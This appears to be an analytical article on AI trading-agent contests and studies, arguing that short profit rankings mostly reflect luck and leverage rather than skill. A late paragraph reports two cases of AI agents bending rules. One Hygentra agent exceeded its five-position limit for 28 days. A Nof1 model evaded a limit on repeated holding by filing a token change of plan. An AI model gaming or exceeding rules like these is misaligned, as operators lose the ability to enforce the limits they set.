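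The contest in which agents could see their ranks could in principle show whether trailing agents take more risk, as some fund managers may. Grok made 158 trades in that contest and Qwen made 1,418, but Sina notes that nobody can tell whether Grok traded so little because it saw the ranking or because of market conditions. Comparing the contest without leverage limits to the baseline would be more useful here, but neither article gives separate results for each contest. Season 2 had not started by late November 2026.

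AI trading arenas nearly always produce a winner to advertise. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, and ThinkAdvisor reports that each had at least one profitable model, while the median model made money in only two.

The models that used high leverage did not win a trading trial run by the University of Hong Kong's business school. *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models that each started with $100,000 and traded mainly currencies for six weeks from April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 used relatively high leverage, and their accounts fell further from their peaks. DeepSeek finished last, with a loss of 15.1%. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and roughly broke even.

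The university first names Qwen as the most profitable model, with a gain of 9.9%, but later gives the best return to Kimi K2.5, which it describes as more careful about risk. Kimi was in the top three either way, and at least one aggressive model did badly.

A result like this is quite likely even if profit rankings favor leverage. Suppose ten agents have no skill, their results are independent and follow bell curves, and two of them use five times as much leverage as the rest. One of those two will come first about 62% of the time, and a cautious agent will win the other 38%. One of the two will also come last about 62% of the time. Researchers would need many contests to find out whether leverage helps an agent reach the top, and each of these trials is a single contest.

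### Two runs of the same model

Because a live contest can't be repeated, Jackson Wang (2026) replayed past markets in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. The agents traded 56 large US stocks in three periods: a rally in 2026, a falling market in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. They saw each headline only after its publication time. In some runs, Wang also hid the names and dates so that a model would be less likely to recognize the period.

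In 54 pairs of runs that differed only in the random seed, the two returns were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 period, the average returns of the best and worst of the six models were 8.7 points apart.

If returns follow a bell curve, a typical difference of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. If six equally good models each ran once, the best and worst results would then differ by about 12 points on average. A table of single runs could therefore show a wider spread than Wang found between the models' averages, even if the models were equally good.

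These agents couldn't borrow and kept about half of their money in cash. Leverage would make the gaps due to luck larger.

Wang then separated what each agent earned by choosing stocks from what it earned by being exposed to the market. The method fits this equation to a run's daily returns:

return above T-bills = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

T-bills are short-term government debt that pays interest at almost no risk. The market term is the S&P 500's return that day minus the T-bill return. The other three terms are the extra returns from small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. Each b measures how strongly the agent's returns moved with that factor. An agent with a market exposure (*beta*) of 0.5 gains about 0.5% when the market rises 1% and loses about as much when it falls 1%. *Alpha* is the average return that the four factors don't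 explain, which might be due to skill.

The table, which covers runs with hidden names, shows why this matters for rankings. The index gained 12.1% in the first period and lost 18.6% in the second.

| Model | Beta, 2026 | Return, 2026 | Beta, 2022 | Return, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | +8.1% | 0.55 | +0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 | +7.8% | 0.29 | −3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | +7.2% | 0.58 | −5.3% |
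| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | +6.3% | 0.46 | −8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.23 | +2.4% | 0.01 | +1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.19 | −0.6% | 0.25 | −1.6% |

The two models with the least market exposure took the last two places in the rising market, but came first and third in the falling market of 2022. Haiku 5.5 came first that year by having almost no exposure to stocks. Sonnet did well in both periods, but it had only one run in each, so its results could easily be luck.

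In the median run, the market and the other three factors accounted for 78% of the return, measured by the absolute sizes of its components. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, where 50 would mean no skill.

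Some agents may still have had skill. The estimate of alpha from a single run has a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to stand out from chance, which few human fund managers could achieve.

### Risk set by the user

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two much larger groups of agents. The researchers work at DX Research Group, the company that built both systems, but most of what they report is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe.

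The first system, DX Terminal Pro, ran 3,505 agents for 21 days in early 2026. The agents used their users' real money to trade 12 *memecoins*, cryptocurrencies that people buy mostly because they are popular. The second system, DXAP, had between 500 and 600 agents over the summer. Most of them traded with pretend money at live prices, and they could use leverage.

Users of DXAP set their agent's risk level on a slider from 1 to 5. Each step up added about 0.4x to the agent's leverage, for a total increase of about 1.7x from the lowest setting to the highest. When a user's written instructions specified a leverage level, the agent usually followed it closely.

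The agents did not adjust their leverage to market conditions. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving before the trade. Prices in the most volatile group moved nearly six times as much as in the calmest, but median leverage was 5x in every group. The share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile, and the median return fell from −0.1% to −1.0%.

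Liquidations were also concentrated in one combination of settings. Agents that followed price trends and had the highest trading frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but suffered 62% of the liquidations (128 of 205). Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had none in 411 positions. Real traders would probably have suffered more liquidations, because the simulated exchange allowed losses to grow about twice as large as a real exchange would before closing a position.

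Prompts that required the agent to work out how far the price could move before liquidation didn't make it trade more safely. Agents that stated this figure took positions of the same size as before, and their positions were liquidated more often (5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2%).

Neither system showed any sign of skill at predicting prices. In the memecoin market, the median agent lost about half of its money, partly because each trade cost 2.3% in fees. In DXAP, the agents lost money even before fees. They made a profit on 41% of their completed trades in the last four days measured, while a comparison group of human traders did so on 50%. (The researchers drew that group from an exchange's leaderboard, so it may include too many successful traders.)

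The typical memecoin agent lost half its money, but about 16% of the agents, more than 500, finished with a profit. That is enough to fill a long list of successful traders.

### Sorting by luck and exposure

If agents differ little in skill and a lot in leverage, ranking them by profit over a few weeks will mostly sort them by luck and exposure. Both conditions seem to hold here. Barton and colleagues gave leading models the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions, although the models differed sharply in how consistently they made the same choice.

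The shrinkage formula gives a rough idea of how little we can learn from a short contest. Suppose agents' true alphas have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year. With Wang's standard error of about 7 points, only around 7% of the variance in measured alphas after a year would reflect real differences. After 17 trading days, that share would be about half a percent. Ranking by raw profit is even worse, because profit also depends on exposure.

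Which agents rank highest then depends on the market. If most agents bet on rising prices, the most leveraged ones will lead after a good month and trail after a bad one. An investor who picks the leader after a good month may therefore get an agent that takes unusually large risks. In DXAP, the user who created the agent set its risk level with a slider, so the investor would also be picking that setting.

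Simulated trading adds another problem, because the organizer has to assume how quickly and at what price each order goes through. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) found that different assumptions can change the agents' ranking. The largest change came in a short test with volatile prices and only two assets.

None of these studies directly shows selection favoring volatile agents the way it does in the example of steady and volatile candidates. Showing this would require ranking many agents whose leverage is known, picking the top ones, and checking whether they used more leverage than the rest and did worse afterward. DX Research Group's records might be large enough for this, but its paper doesn't report the comparison.

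### Whether the winners keep winning

The most direct test of whether winning AI traders keep winning is very small. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) spent six and a half months following four agents built by their own company, Hygentra. Most of the trades were simulated at live prices. The researchers ranked the agents each week by average return per trade and compared 13 pairs of consecutive weeks.

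The leader kept first place in 6 of the 13 pairs of weeks. Random rankings would have kept the same leader in about 29% of pairs, or roughly 4, and would have done so in 6 or more pairs about 15% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance. When market conditions were similar in both weeks, the leader stayed first in only 2 of 6 pairs.

One agent led in 10 of the 18 weeks that could be ranked. Its average winning trade gained 5.0% and its average losing trade lost 4.3%, while the other agents' wins and losses averaged between 0.9% and 1.7%. Naja and colleagues point out that ranking by return per trade favors the agent with the largest trades. Besides being more volatile, this agent also had the best average return over the whole period. But 76% of its trades were bets on falling prices, and the period included a 29% fall in the market.

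Alpha Arena gives a cruder comparison. Just after Season 1.5, Aigazine reported that Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek v3.1, the top two models of the first season, each had a balance of about $5,950, down from $10,000. Grok finished fifth in the first season, and a newer version of it won the second. A newer version of Qwen then did well again in Hong Kong. The markets and models changed too much between these contests for the results to show whether success lasts.

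These trading tests provide little evidence about rule-bending. In one run, the Hygentra agent that led most often held up to seven positions at once, though the limit was five, and it stayed over the limit for 28 days. Nothing suggests that this raised its return per trade. In one of Nof1's early tests, a model wasn't allowed to hold its positions unchanged more than three times in a row, so it filed a token change of plan and went back to holding. Nof1 doesn't report that this workaround earned the model any money.

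blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* reports that spectators could automatically copy the models' trades through services such as Coinpilot. None of these studies measured how many did so, or whether they chose the leader, as most copiers did in the Heidelberg experiment. If DeepSeek's profit peaked at $13,000, someone who started copying it then and continued until the season ended would have lost about 54%.

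The agents seem to respond to rankings. DXAP showed each agent a list of coins that included the day's top three gainers. Agents were 1.75 times as likely to trade the third-place gainer as they would have been if it had just missed the top three.
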